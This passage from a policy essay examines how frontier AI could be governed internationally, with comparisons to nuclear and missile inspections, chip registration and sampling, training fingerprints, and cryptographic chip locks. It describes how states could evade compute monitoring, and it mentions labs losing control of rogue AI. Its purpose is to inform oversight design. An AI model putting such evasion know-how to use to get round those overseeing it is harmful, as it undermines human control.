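- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
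- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish draft standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. But the G20 decides by consensus and can't enforce its decisions, so the United States could block the compact or sign it and do nothing. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham also wants an international agreement before a dedicated British law. If the talks fail, Britain will have lost a year in which it could have set rules for every model sold there.

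### Bengio's network of laboratories

In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, Bengio calls for a "plan B" in case regulation fails. Several democracies would fund independent nonprofit laboratories to develop AI that can defend people against rogue systems.

Bengio rejects a for-profit company for this work because its investors would want market share. It would have reason to keep discoveries from other laboratories and would favour AI that acts autonomously, since safer, non-autonomous AI has fewer commercial uses. He rejects a single state because even a democracy can suffer a political collapse, and a government might use the technology against other countries or its own opponents. If several laboratories were at a similar level, the others could counterbalance one that fell into the wrong hands or lost control of its AI.

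An umbrella organisation would coordinate the laboratories, pool computing power and some of the money, and set safety rules, including a ban on using AI for military or economic dominance. The laboratories would share their methods with each other but keep them from the public, so that attackers could not prepare for new defences. Universities and companies would receive safe discoveries in fields such as medicine. Bengio would link the umbrella organisation to a global institution such as the UN to stop a few rich democracies from keeping all the power.

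The balance between laboratories depends on defence being about as easy as attack. An equally capable AI may be able to repair software flaws before a rogue system exploits them, but it can't recall an engineered virus. Sharing secrets between laboratories also gives thieves more targets. If each of five laboratories had a 3 per cent chance a year of losing the shared secrets, the chance that at least one would lose them in a given year would be 14 per cent. The secrecy makes it harder for voters to check whether the laboratories keep to their mission.

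Money may be the greatest obstacle. CERN spends well over a billion Swiss francs a year, about 2 per cent of the commitments Anthropic alone must meet in the twelve months after September 2026. A network on CERN's scale could study safety and test defences, but it could not match a frontier developer unless governments paid far more or companies gave it their models.

### How nuclear inspectors work

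The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material and let the agency inspect it. Inspectors work much like auditors in a warehouse. They compare a plant's records with what they count and measure:

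Missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships 290 should have 510 left. If inspectors find 502, then 8 kilograms are missing, which the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as enough for one bomb. Seals and cameras monitor the plant between visits, and dust samples can reveal work the plant never declared. The agency aims to detect a loss of separated plutonium within about a month, because a state could quickly turn it into a weapon.

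Measurement errors limit this method. In a plant that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, an error of 1 per cent is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. A state can also hide a whole programme. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq worked secretly on a bomb while inspectors regularly visited the material it had declared. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared sites, but countries can refuse to sign it.

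IAEA inspectors can't order anyone to stop. The agency's board can report a country to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. Inspectors found inconsistencies in North Korea's declaration in 1992. North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly cover countries without nuclear weapons. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have nuclear weapons, and the treaty does not require them to accept the same inspections. An AI agency, by contrast, would have to inspect the United States and China, which have the most capable models.

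### What the missile inspectors could check

The INF Treaty, an agreement between two armed rivals, is a closer parallel. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in December 1987, banning American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two sides exchanged lists of their missiles and sites, and inspectors then counted the missiles and watched their destruction. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692. For the first three years, each side could also make 20 short-notice visits a year. The inspectors named the site only after they had arrived in the country, and their hosts had to get them there within nine hours.

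The United States and the Soviet Union could each keep up to 30 inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk still made a permitted missile that partly resembled a banned one. American inspectors could measure vehicles big enough to carry the banned missile, X-ray what was inside and open as many as eight missile canisters a year. They could not enter the factory, so the Soviet Union kept most of its manufacturing secrets.

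The inspectors could visit only sites on the agreed lists, and each country relied on its satellites to watch the rest. Inspections ended in 2001. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019. China had never joined and had built many missiles that the treaty would have banned, which gave the United States another reason to leave.

### Chips, data centres and software

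AI chips are the best candidates for this kind of inspection because a large training run needs thousands of them and very few factories can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. Inspectors could register each chip as it leaves the factory and later check that its owner still has it.

Large data centres are also hard to hide. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations that lasts 90 days needs about 32,000 chips. With cooling, they might use 45 megawatts, about as much as 37,000 American homes. Satellite images can show a building with that much cooling equipment, but not what its chips are calculating.

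Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 32,000 of them for a banned run. If inspectors choose 100 chips at random and can tell what each has been used for, they have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 32,000. They would have to return more often than every 90 days, or the run could finish between visits.

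Unregistered chips are a much harder problem, as undeclared sites were in Iraq. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a middle estimate of 140,000 AI chips smuggled into China in 2024, enough for four runs of this size. A cheat could also spread the work over a year and need only about 8,000 chips. Better training methods also keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. If it keeps falling by two-thirds a year, the rate Davidson and colleagues give, a model that needs 32,000 chips today would need about 400 in four years. Counting chips can therefore slow the spread of a dangerous ability, but probably not prevent it permanently.

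The nuclear method works poorly for software. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so there is no gap in the stock as there is when someone steals plutonium. A developer can also replace a harmless model with a dangerous one an hour after the inspectors leave. Yonadav Shavit proposed a partial solution in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model in training, a short code that changes if the weights change. The developer would hand over its training records, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to check whether the fingerprints matched.

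Repeating the training work on a computer that both sides trust could show how a developer trained a model without letting inspectors take the model away, but somebody would have to supply that computer. The inspectors would still have to decide whether the model was dangerous. Inspectors at the Votkinsk missile plant could recognise a banned missile by its dimensions, but no comparable measurement exists for AI.

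### Approval built into the chips

Inspectors usually find a violation after it has begun, but hardware could in principle prevent one. A chip would carry out a set number of operations and then stop until it received a new digital permission, which only the holders of a secret key could issue.

Several parties can share such a key so that none of them can use it alone. In a simple version, the key is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each party knows one other point on the line. Any two parties can combine their points to find the line and therefore the key, but one point alone reveals nothing, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. With a curve instead of a line, the designers can require three or more parties. In practice, the parties would combine partial signatures so that nobody ever held the complete key.

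For example, the United States, China, the EU, India and a UN agency might each hold a share, and three of the five would be needed to renew permission every month. If each party independently failed to sign in 5 per cent of months because of a technical fault, the chips would stop by mistake about once in 70 years. If all five had to sign, they would stop in 23 per cent of months. But under the three-of-five rule, any three parties could shut down the data centres of the other two. The United States and China would probably each demand a veto, which would let either shut down the other's data centres.

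Existing chips have some of the necessary parts, such as circuits that check their own software at start-up. The larger problems remain unsolved:

- **Tampering:** the owner has the chip in hand and can spend months trying to disable the lock.
- **Shared failure:** a flaw in one chip exists in every chip of the same design.
- **Old chips:** millions of chips in use have no such lock.
- **Purpose:** a limit on operations applies equally to medical research and malware.
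- **Sabotage:** a hacker who prevented enough parties from signing could stop hospitals and power companies from using AI.

Buyers may also refuse the chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market, though Nvidia denied there were any. Chinese officials would be even less likely to accept a lock they knew about unless their own engineers could examine the design. It would be safer to start with chips that only report their location or workload, since a reporting fault would not shut anything down.

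### Would the rivals agree?

President Trump has called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). When the Security Council discussed frontier AI on 23 September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that fears about control were no reason to constrain AI with a new global structure (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Russia's delegate wanted each state to decide its own controls, according to China's state news agency (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). The Irish Times reports that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN (*Are global controls needed for AI?*, 2026). China gives up little by taking this position while American opposition makes such oversight unlikely.

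Even so, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that month to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, with a dialogue planned for November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). Such a channel falls far short of inspection, but both governments evidently see some shared danger. The missile treaty also shows that rivals can accept inspectors without trusting each other. Washington and Moscow wanted detailed inspections because each expected the other to cheat.

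The race with China is still a serious objection, because a government that honours a limit while its rival secretly breaks it could lose its lead. A limit is therefore worth accepting only if inspectors can detect cheating before it makes a decisive difference. For now, they could do this for large training runs at known sites, but not for small or hidden ones.

Treaties often take years to negotiate. The missile talks took six years from opening to signing, two years longer than ChatGPT had existed by late 2026. But in July 1963, after years of deadlock, American, British and Soviet negotiators finished a partial ban on nuclear tests in ten days. They did it by leaving out underground tests, because they could not agree on inspections. Governments could likewise start with AI rules they can already check and add others as inspection improves.

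Amodei told the Security Council that countries could begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). He also wants systems that let states verify what a frontier model can do. The ban would be weak without them. In 1972 governments agreed to ban biological weapons but created no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union went on to run a huge secret programme.

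Other countries can act before the United States and China reach an agreement. They could make access to their markets conditional on inspection, and the Netherlands and Japan already restrict exports of chip-making machines. Using either measure against the United States would invite retaliation, so a more realistic first step is to develop inspection methods and test them on their own data centres.

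### Who would supervise a world body?

A world body that could stop any AI project would be a single point of failure. Someone who disagreed with it could not escape its authority by moving to another country, as they can with a national regulator. A group of states might capture it and use it to hold back their rivals. A member state could also use its inspections for spying. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

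The best protection against misuse of an international supervisor's power is to divide its jobs among separate bodies. One could assess the science, another could set standards, and a third could inspect and publish what it finds. Governments would keep the authority to order a stop in their own territory, where companies could appeal to the courts. Inspection teams could include people from rival countries, who would watch each other as well as the site. The inspectors' mandate could lapse every five years unless most member states, including some from each rival bloc, voted to renew it.

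A system divided in this way would be weaker against a powerful state that ignored it, as the IAEA was against North Korea. A stronger body might stop such a state, but it would need the means to coerce a nuclear power, and nobody has worked out how to keep an organisation with those means under control. It is safer to begin with inspectors who can only report. If they found a secret training run, other governments could still refuse to sell more chips to the country running it.
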